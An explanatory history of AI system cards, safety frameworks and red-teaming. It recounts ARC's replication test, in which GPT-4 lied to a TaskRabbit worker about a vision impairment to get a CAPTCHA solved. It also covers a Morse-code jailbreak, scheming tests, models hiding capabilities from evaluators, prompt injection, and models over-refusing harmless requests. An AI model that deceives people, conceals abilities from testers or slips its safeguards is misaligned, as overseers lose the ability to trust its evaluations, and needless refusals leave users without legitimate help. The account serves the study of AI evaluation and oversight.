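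In 2022, Furkan Gursoy and Ioannis Kakadiaris used the name "system card" for another kind of document, a scorecard showing the results of an audit of an AI system that helps public bodies make decisions. Meta, by contrast, had explained its own product to the people using it.

### DALL·E 2 and a list of dangers

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. The product's web page had a link at the bottom to a document called "Risks and Limitations". The document's file name was system-card.md, as a link in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows, but Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) called it a model card.

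The DALL·E 2 document was mainly about harm. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *DALL-E 2 Reported for Gender and Racially Biased Outputs* mentions disinformation, explicit images, and gender and racial bias. OpenAI illustrated the bias with pictures of lawyers and flight attendants that the model had produced. Such examples show that a model can produce stereotypes, but not how often it does. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox that the field still had no standard way to measure such bias.

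Reducing one harm could also increase another. OpenAI filtered sexual pictures out of DALL·E 2's training data, partly because such pictures disproportionately harm women, but the filtering led the model to produce fewer pictures of women in general.

In February, before announcing DALL·E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for faults in it. One of their main suggestions was to give only trusted users access at first, and OpenAI agreed. About 400 people could use DALL·E 2 at the time of Vox's article, including employees, board members, academics and artists, and none could use it commercially. OpenAI had been less careful with GPT-3, which companies were using commercially while researchers were still studying its biases.

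OpenAI also banned violent, adult and political pictures, among others. Filters checked users' text and uploaded images, and people and software watched for misuse. OpenAI used technical methods to stop the model from making realistic pictures of real people's faces. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported that some experts thought such safeguards missed the main problem, which they saw as the growing use of large language models.

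OpenAI widened access in stages. By 18 May users had made over three million pictures, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and the company had begun to admit up to 1,000 new users a week. It invited a million people from its waiting list in July and opened the service to everyone in September. The outside testers had therefore influenced a decision about release as well as a document. But they could not remove every risk of a limited release. OpenAI acknowledged in "Risks and Limitations" that even a harmless preview might encourage others to invest in the same technology.

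### Who tested GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI started recruiting outside testers the same month. More than 50 experts took part, from fields including fairness, AI alignment, disinformation, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose these fields partly because earlier models had caused problems in them and partly because users were becoming interested in using language models there.

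OpenAI chose the testers for their research or work experience. It admitted that this favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought their backgrounds had probably affected how they tested the model's political views and values, and that its way of finding testers favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. The testers could easily have missed a danger familiar mainly to people in other countries or occupations.

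The outside experts used early versions of GPT-4 and later versions with unfinished safeguards. On 10 March 2023, four days before the launch, OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the release version. Most of the experts' findings therefore concern versions the public never used.

### Twelve areas of risk

OpenAI arranged its findings under twelve headings, while conceding that the categories overlapped and that other people might have chosen different ones.

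| Risk area | An example of what OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) | Users may become less alert to errors as a model becomes more truthful. |
| Harmful content | An early version could produce advice on self-harm and material useful for planning attacks. |
| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | GPT-4 worked less well for speakers of some languages. |
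| Disinformation and influence operations | GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. |
| Weapons | GPT-4 could shorten research on dangerous materials by several hours. |
| Privacy | Somebody could combine GPT-4 with outside data to try to identify private individuals. |
| Cybersecurity | GPT-4 could draft realistic phishing emails but was poor at building attacks on software. |
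| Risky emergent behaviours, such as seeking power | Early versions were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. |
| Interactions with other systems | With added tools, GPT-4 could find and help to buy chemicals. |
| Economic impacts | OpenAI expected effects even on jobs that need years of education, such as legal services. |
| Acceleration (a faster race between developers) | Forecasters expected a later launch to slow the race. |
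| Overreliance | Cautious wording may make users trust the model too much. |

The evidence varied greatly between areas. For weapons, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases, GPT-4 saved them several hours and gave equally accurate information. This comparison shows what the model adds to what people can already find, but OpenAI did not say in this part of the card how many questions the testers asked. The testers also found that many answers were too vague to use and that longer answers contained more errors, and they could not get GPT-4 to design new biochemical substances. They did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to develop weapons.

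The chemistry example shows why OpenAI wanted to look beyond the model. A tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the scientific literature, looking up molecules, planning their synthesis and checking whether a supplier sold them. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 and the tools found alternatives that the tester could buy. When the tester tried to order one, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI did not know whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher or made a mistake. A test of GPT-4 alone would have revealed neither what it could do with the tools nor the weakness in the supplier's check.

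OpenAI asked people with good records in forecasting competitions how much different ways of launching GPT-4 would accelerate the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, though it had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this concern. It called its forecasting method experimental.

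OpenAI asked for more robust tests in all these areas and better measurements of how often different models behave harmfully. It did not say in advance what result would have stopped the launch. Developers began to publish danger thresholds later in 2023.

### GPT-4 before and after its safeguards

OpenAI compared GPT-4-early, which had learned to follow instructions but had few safeguards, with GPT-4-launch, which had further training to be helpful and harmless. The comparison lets readers see what the model might do if its safeguards failed.

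OpenAI made GPT-4 safer mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked several answers to the same request. A separate reward model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The trained model was safer, but it still gave harmful answers where the instructions to the human trainers had been unclear, and it had become too ready to refuse harmless requests.

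OpenAI therefore added what it called rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that use human-written rules to sort answers into categories, such as a polite refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or an acceptable reply. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. It also had models rewrite forbidden requests as harmless ones with almost the same wording, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell them apart.

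In most of the printed examples, GPT-4-early gave at least the start of a harmful answer and GPT-4-launch refused. In a few, GPT-4-launch did less well. Asked for an antisemitic statement that Twitter would not remove, it produced a sentence expressing dislike of people who follow Judaism. Asked for a program that scores attractiveness by gender and race, it responded that attractiveness is subjective, but then began to explain how to write one. OpenAI said it had picked the examples to illustrate particular concerns, so they cannot show how much safer the launch version was overall.

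Most of the figures compare GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5:

| Measure | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Avoiding false claims about the world | 19 percentage points higher |
| Avoiding invented additions to a text it was given | 29 percentage points higher |
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | 82% less often |
| Following OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as medical questions | 29% more often |
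| Producing toxic text on a public test, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% |

These improvements are large, but it is unclear how much the safeguards contributed, because GPT-4 was also more capable than GPT-3.5. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 would have been better. OpenAI came closest to this with TruthfulQA, a public test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Its work on hallucinations raised accuracy on the test from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%.

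Another weakness of the hallucination results is that OpenAI used GPT-4 itself, alongside human reviewers, to detect invented additions to a text, and a model may miss its own kind of mistake. For false claims about the world, OpenAI used real answers that people had flagged as untrue.

Readers also had to be careful with percentages. OpenAI said in its public announcement, *GPT-4* (2023), that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual responses. This could describe the same result as a gain of 19 percentage points, though it sounds much better. If GPT-3.5 scored 48% and GPT-4 scored 67%, for instance, the difference would be 19 points, which is about 40% of 48.

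Outside the model, OpenAI relied on usage policies, staff who reviewed possible misuse, and software that looked for forbidden content. The company could warn, suspend or ban users. These safeguards are much of the reason to call the document a system card, but OpenAI's description of them includes no figures for how much misuse they caught. OpenAI also excluded from the card's scope giving GPT-4 images and training it further for a customer's own purpose.

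OpenAI acknowledged that people could still get around the safeguards with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. It later added to the card an example discovered by Shane Jones, a software engineer. GPT-4 would sometimes pass on a request to DALL·E 3 in Morse code after refusing the same request in English.

### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, ran the test that attracted the most attention. OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4 to find out whether the model could replicate autonomously, that is, set up copies of itself and acquire resources without human help. A model that could do this might be difficult to shut down.

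ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers then considered whether such a program, running on a rented computer with a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, make copies of itself and become harder to stop. They broke the problem into smaller tasks, including:

- carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person;
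- setting up a freely available language model on a new server;
- making sensible plans that took account of its own weaknesses;
- hiding its traces on the server it was using;
- hiring people through services such as TaskRabbit, a website for small jobs.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication.

In one task, which became famous, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

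The exchange was an example of a task that ARC had conducted with the model, though press accounts often described it as an AI deciding by itself to hire and deceive a human. Many retellings also left out the overall result, that GPT-4 could not do what ARC was testing for. The episode is still good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie when one helped with a task, and that the lie could work. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would have tried to do without the researchers' setup, and one example cannot show how often it would lie.

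The reassuring conclusion also has limits, because ARC could not give the model extra training for the tasks, which might have improved its performance. ARC also did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, two areas where the earlier versions had fallen short. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that "the current model is probably not yet capable" of autonomous replication, but later wrote that ARC would need to test the released version, and do its own training, before anybody could make a reliable judgement. The later statement fits the evidence better, because ARC's experiments, though a useful first attempt at an outside test, did not check the safety of the product that OpenAI released.

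### Where fairness and safety research meet

OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its GPT-4 system card that the document "takes inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards". OpenAI took from system cards the idea of covering safeguards outside the model, such as usage rules, access limits and monitoring. Neither concept came from AI safety research, but OpenAI applied both to a list of risks that included that field's main concerns.

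Fairness research had clearly influenced the GPT-4 system card's section on harms of representation (demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of a group), allocation (unequal access to things such as jobs) and quality of service (products that work worse for some people). For example, some versions of GPT-4 hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. When asked who was getting married, GPT-4-early gave examples of couples with one typically male and one typically female name.

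OpenAI concentrated on representation and did little testing of allocation. It said that anyone considering GPT-4 for decisions about opportunities or resources would need to evaluate carefully how the model performed for different groups. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted developers to report such results themselves. The accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did compare performance in different languages on a translated set of multiple-choice questions, but that comparison does not show, for example, how the model would rate job applications from men and women.

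The sections on power-seeking and acceleration came from a different tradition. OpenAI cited theoretical work arguing that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system might seek them even if nobody had asked it to. That concern was the reason for ARC's test. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader in a discussion titled *GPT-4* had not finished the 60-page card but singled out the test as potentially good cooperation between organisations.

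The two fields' concerns overlap most directly in the treatment of refusals. Training a model to refuse can stop it from answering questions that invite stereotypes. But OpenAI pointed out that a model might refuse to write discriminatory material about one group and agree to write it about another, in which case the safeguard would create a new inequality. It also warned that a filter might pass a love story about a heterosexual couple but flag a similar one with queer characters as unsafe. Jigsaw's toxicity classifier had made a similar mistake years earlier.

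Language is another example. OpenAI had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view. A fairness researcher would worry that speakers of other languages were getting a worse product, and a safety researcher would worry that somebody could get around the safeguards by switching languages. Reporting test results separately for each language would help both.

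### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-4's dangers than about how it had built the model. In the technical report, which included the system card, OpenAI said that GPT-4 used the Transformer design common to modern language models, and that it had trained the model on public and licensed data and then with human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, amount of computing, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

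The omissions were serious by the standard of the original model card, in which developers were supposed to describe how they had trained the model and, if possible, what data they had used. Without this information, outsiders can find biased or false answers but struggle to trace their causes.

The secrecy also made test scores harder to check. If exam questions were in a model's training data, its score may partly reflect memory. OpenAI looked for such questions, ran each exam with and without them, and reported the lower score. During these checks, it found that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a collection of tests, in the training data, so it left those results out. The checks were good practice, but nobody without access to the training data could repeat them.

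Safety is a reasonable ground for withholding some technical details, since publishing them might help other developers build equally dangerous systems or speed up the race that OpenAI's forecasters had considered. But OpenAI did not say which details it withheld for safety and which for commercial advantage, and the same omissions served both purposes. It promised to share more details with additional outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh safety and competition against the scientific value of openness.

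The system card did fill in one small part of the missing information by describing how OpenAI had used classifiers and word lists to find and remove inappropriate erotic text from the training data. On the basis of this description, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, an assessment of how transparent the company was about GPT-4, gave it a point for disclosing how it had curated its data. That seems generous for an account of one filter. The assessment gave no point for data augmentation, the steps a developer takes to add to its data, because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about them.

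## 2023 and 2024: safety reports are promised and tied to danger thresholds

OpenAI had decided for itself what to put in the GPT-4 system card. Four months later, in July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would all publish safety reports. The wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of eight voluntary commitments. Under the sixth, a company would publish a report for every significant new model within the commitments' scope, covering:

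- the safety evaluations it had run, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it could responsibly disclose them;
- limitations that affect which uses the model is suitable for;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial tests of whether the model was fit to release.

The second and third items could have come from the original model card proposal, while the others are closer to the GPT-4 system card. The list does not mention training data. The companies also promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and discrimination.

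The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so a company could release a model as capable as GPT-4 without having to publish a report. It also set no deadline for reports. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023), pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

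Eight more companies signed up in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They affirmed the promise to report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

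| Commitments signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| White House (July 2023) and Seoul | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House (September 2023) and Seoul | Cohere, IBM |
| White House only (September 2023) | Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| Seoul only | G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

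The table shows the original Seoul signatories; others joined later. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made the July commitments.

Each company could choose its own thresholds, and Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments* reported that nobody had agreed on a common, precise definition. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds. The companies could also withhold information that would increase risk or that was too commercially sensitive to justify publishing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twenty companies that had made the Seoul promise by March 2025 and twelve that had published a policy. Some later reports on individual models were published late or not at all.

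### From a threshold to a release decision

A safety framework is supposed to connect tests to decisions in five steps:

1. The developer names a danger threshold, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon.
2. It runs evaluations to estimate whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. It allows a margin for error, because tests can miss abilities and models improve between tests.
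4. The result determines which safeguards the developer needs and whether it may release the model or continue training it.
5. The developer records the tests, the result and the safeguards in the system card.

Unlike the model card, this mechanism came from AI safety research. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and credited the approach to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the part of the Alignment Research Center that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself.

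Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes that a model directly caused, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little risk because they are unreliable or not much better than a search engine.

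A model would reach ASL-3 if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it could succeed at 50% of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. It would also reach ASL-3 if somebody could bring out either ability with extra work that cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

Anthropic specified two kinds of safeguard for ASL-3 models. Containment measures, mainly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained such a model. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone, including staff, used the model. For example, leading experts had to be unable to get seriously dangerous help from the model after trying for at least dozens of hours on each subject. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release.

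Anthropic expressed its margin for error in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvements in method. It would test a model whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements from new tools and techniques. The tests were supposed to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that danger point is D, a model just below D/6 passes. Before the next test it can grow to at most:

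$$4 \times \frac{D}{6} = \frac{2D}{3}$$

The model is then still below D, which leaves some room for training to continue while the testers work. Because nobody knows D, Anthropic had to guess how easy to make the tests so that a model would fail them early enough.

If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could also investigate whether the test had been too cautious, and replace it. This was reasonable, since some early tests were bound to be poor, but it gave the company a way to move a threshold when it became inconvenient. The board had to approve any change to the policy.

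### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Aleksander Mądry, whose work on adversarial training had held up in the 2018 retests of defences, led its Preparedness team. "We really need to have science," he said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

OpenAI rated models separately for cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It would rate each model before and after adding safeguards. The CBRN levels show how the ratings were supposed to work:

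| Level | What the model can do | Consequence if the risk stays at this level after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Gives experts meaningful extra help in making a known threat | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or helps anyone with basic training make a threat | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
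| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone make a known one, or completes the work with laboratory equipment and no human | OpenAI may not develop it further, except to make it safer |

OpenAI planned to test more often than Anthropic, whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major new technique appeared. It promised to forecast when a model would reach each level, rather than set a numerical buffer, and it called its thresholds speculative. It also promised to test the "worst known case", including versions of the model it had specially trained for a particular misuse.

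An advisory group from across the company would review the evidence, but OpenAI's leaders would make the decision, and could do so without the group. Only the board could overrule them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased that the framework existed but thought the Critical thresholds were too high. He also objected that it depended on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the measurements. OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, although in its examples it added "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

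### What had changed by 2026

Both companies have since made their rules more detailed and, in some respects, less strict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still contained its main promise, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its promise to pause development without such safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

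Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, and Risk Reports, some of them with outside review. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to develop a way of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find them. It announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had succeeded in October. A dated public goal is easier to check than a vague threshold. But missing one would mainly embarrass Anthropic, whereas under the 2023 policy it was supposed to stop training if a safeguard was not in place.

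OpenAI simplified its levels in April 2025. Under the new *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework's tracked categories. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* replaced the scorecard with two documents, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI acknowledged the change publicly and the overall risk did not rise meaningfully.

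By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The emphasis had shifted from release to the stages before it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI describes safeguards for three stages: isolating models during research, monitoring them closely when staff use them, and preventing misuse after release.

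### The GPT-4o system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) was an early attempt to apply the first Preparedness Framework. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation and answer in about a third of a second. OpenAI released it for text in May 2024 and published the card on 8 August, citing its promise to the White House. Customers had therefore used the text version for almost three months before the full safety report came out. The delay broke no rule because the promise had no deadline.

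More than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, so they were less concentrated in the English-speaking West than the GPT-4 testers.

| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, with speech and text, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, with images added and longer conversations |
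| 3 | 65 | Candidate versions with improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in real-time conversations through the iPhone app |

The numbers add up to 170, so some people may have taken part in more than one phase. The last phase tested the product as customers would use it, unlike most of the expert testing of GPT-4.

OpenAI used what the testers found to design measurements. For example, it measured how often GPT-4o correctly refused to identify people from their voices, and the rate rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. GPT-4o also occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked, so OpenAI added a separate classifier that stopped the conversation if the model's voice deviated from the approved one. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

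The card also partly continued the practice of disaggregated evaluation. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English voices from a wide range of countries. Scores were slightly lower than with its standard voices, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI generated the spoken questions with software and admitted that they might not represent real users' intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. This is a serious limitation because OpenAI had also seen signs that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards, though it called this evidence anecdotal and gave no figures.

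The ratings came next:

| Category | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each of 172 hacking challenges, GPT-4o completed 19% at high-school level, 0% at university level and 1% at professional level |
| Biological threats | Low | Experts and novices answered questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a special version that did not refuse |
| Persuasion | Medium | GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots beat professional writing in 3 of 12 cases, but not overall |
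| Autonomy | Low | GPT-4o completed none of 100 attempts at tasks related to copying itself, though it managed some of the steps |

A model's overall rating was the highest of its four category ratings, so GPT-4o was rated medium risk, which allowed OpenAI to release it. The medium rating for persuasion came from its text. In a study with over 3,800 people, GPT-4o's recorded speech had 78% of the effect of human recordings on political opinions, and its live conversations had 65% of the effect of talking to a person. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later.

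The cybersecurity rating is less convincing than it looks, because the hacking challenges measured how well GPT-4o worked by itself. Under the framework, a model reaches Medium if it makes human attackers much more productive, for instance by saving them more than half their time on important tasks. A model that does badly on these challenges could still help attackers that much. OpenAI had sketched a suitable test in the framework, in which security professionals would look for bugs with and without the model, but the card's cybersecurity section reports no results from such a test. The biology test did compare people with different kinds of help, but it covered only one of the four weapon types in the CBRN category.

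### Outside evaluators and the early Claude cards

GPT-4o's card has a separate section for tests by outside organisations. METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, gave the model 86 long tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, research and similar work. It compared the results with those of people given different amounts of time, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested for scheming, which it defined as gaming human oversight to achieve a goal. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about other people's beliefs but weak at using that knowledge in practical tasks, and Apollo considered it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

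Outside tests like these were becoming more common. ARC had tested both GPT-4 and a model similar to Claude 2, and the Seoul signatories promised to explain how outsiders took part in their risk assessments, "if at all". METR and Apollo ran their own tests rather than auditing OpenAI's scorecard. They did so only after OpenAI had released the text version, so their results could not have affected the decision to release it. Apollo used simple agents and made only a modest effort to get the best performance out of the model.

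Anthropic kept the name "model card" for longer than OpenAI did. It published the Claude 2 card in July 2023, two months before its scaling policy, so it could not rate the model under the policy in that card. Anthropic classified Claude 2 as ASL-2 in the policy, where it also promised to publish a model card for each significant new model. In the Claude 3 card, published in March 2024, Anthropic reported tests for biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities under the policy and explained why it still classified the models as ASL-2. That card already served most of the purposes of OpenAI's system cards, but Anthropic did not adopt the name "system card" until February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

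Anthropic also kept some discretion over publication. It promised to share evaluation results "where possible", either in the first model card or later if a delay served safety.

### Why failing a dangerous task proves little

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that it was not possible to find a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. Better testers can only raise the estimate of a model's abilities. Robustness tests have a similar problem, since a stronger attack can only lower a model's robust accuracy.

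A model can fail for reasons that would not stop a determined attacker. It may refuse because of its safety training, which somebody who stole it could remove cheaply. It may lack a tool that somebody builds six months later. Or the testers may not have tried often enough. Suppose that a model has a 3% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is:

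$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$$

GPT-4o failed all 100 attempts at the self-copying tasks, but it could still have a small chance of success. A model with a 3% chance on each attempt would fail all 100 about one time in twenty. Testers would then report a success rate of zero, although anyone who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-4o's ten failures at METR's machine learning tasks are consistent with a much higher success rate, because a model with a 25% chance on each attempt would fail all ten almost 6% of the time.

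Developers have several ways to deal with tests that might underestimate a model. They can remove the refusals before testing, as OpenAI did with the version of GPT-4o used in its biology study. They can also test the steps that a dangerous task requires. METR designed its tasks as prerequisites for abilities such as self-replication, and a model that can't do the easy steps is unlikely to complete the whole task. GPT-4o often got stuck for long periods on simple programming mistakes, which is more reassuring than its score of zero alone. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was meant to cover whatever the testers still missed. Anthropic also promised that if it found it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

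These answers work best for models far from a threshold, where testers can be wrong by a wide margin without much danger. As models improve, they complete the easy steps and use up the buffer, and the decision then depends on details of the threshold that are hard to test. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that biological thresholds can be difficult to set and to evaluate.

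A capable model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic said in 2023 that future ASL-4 models might be aware enough to conceal their abilities in some tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that its current models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Fine-tuning and extra attempts help less against this, because they assume that the model is trying. Anthropic therefore relies on a chain of arguments as well as on test scores: that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely, that the known misbehaviour of its models would do little harm, and that monitoring would probably catch much of the rest.

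## 2022 to 2026: robustness tests for language models and agents

Image researchers could give robustness a precise definition because they limited how far an attacker could alter a picture and knew the picture's correct label. A limit on the size of an edit is of little use for testing language models, because deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite or a translation into Welsh can preserve it. An attacker can also spread one request over ten messages. And testers can't check a chatbot's reply against a label, since a question may have thousands of acceptable answers. For these reasons, language models have no direct equivalent of RobustBench, the ranking of image defences.

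### What testers measure instead

Testers describe the behaviour they want to prevent and then try to produce it. Most tests measure one of these failures:

- Harmful compliance: the model helps with a request that it should refuse, such as a request for help with a weapon.
- Needless refusal: the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.
- Obedience to planted instructions: while working on an email, document or web page, the model follows commands that an outsider hid there. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

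Prompt injection is most serious for agents, which may be able to send emails or spend money. Training a model to refuse harmful requests from its user does not solve the problem, because the user has asked for something innocent.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Tests that check whether a model has reached a danger threshold mostly measure what it can do.

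A grader decides whether each answer counts as a failure. The grader may be a person, a classifier trained on labelled answers, or another language model with written instructions, known as an LLM judge. With agents, ordinary software can often do the job by checking, for example, whether the agent sent the email that the planted instruction demanded. Testers usually summarise the results as an attack success rate:

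$$\mathrm{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{1 \le j \le k}\, g(y_{ij})$$

N is the number of test cases and k is the number of attempts at each. The model's answer to attempt j at case i is y, and g is 1 if the grader calls that answer a failure and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum means that one failure in k attempts counts as a failure for the whole case. Robust accuracy for images also scores each case by its worst result, but there the tester knows the correct label, whereas g is the grader's judgement and can be wrong.

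A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need harmless requests. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. When developers improve one result, they often worsen the other. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted.

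### The first large red-teaming studies

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to hold conversations with language models and try to make them behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end of the conversation rated how well the attack had gone. The researchers published 38,961 of these attacks.

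They compared models of three sizes and four kinds. One kind had no safety measures, one was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one was trained with human feedback. The fourth kind produced 16 replies each time and showed the worker the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. Only the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The models that filtered their replies were the hardest to attack overall, but often because they were evasive. Reviewers also disagreed a good deal about which attacks had succeeded.

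Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, automated the process in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions produced more than 18,000 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive.

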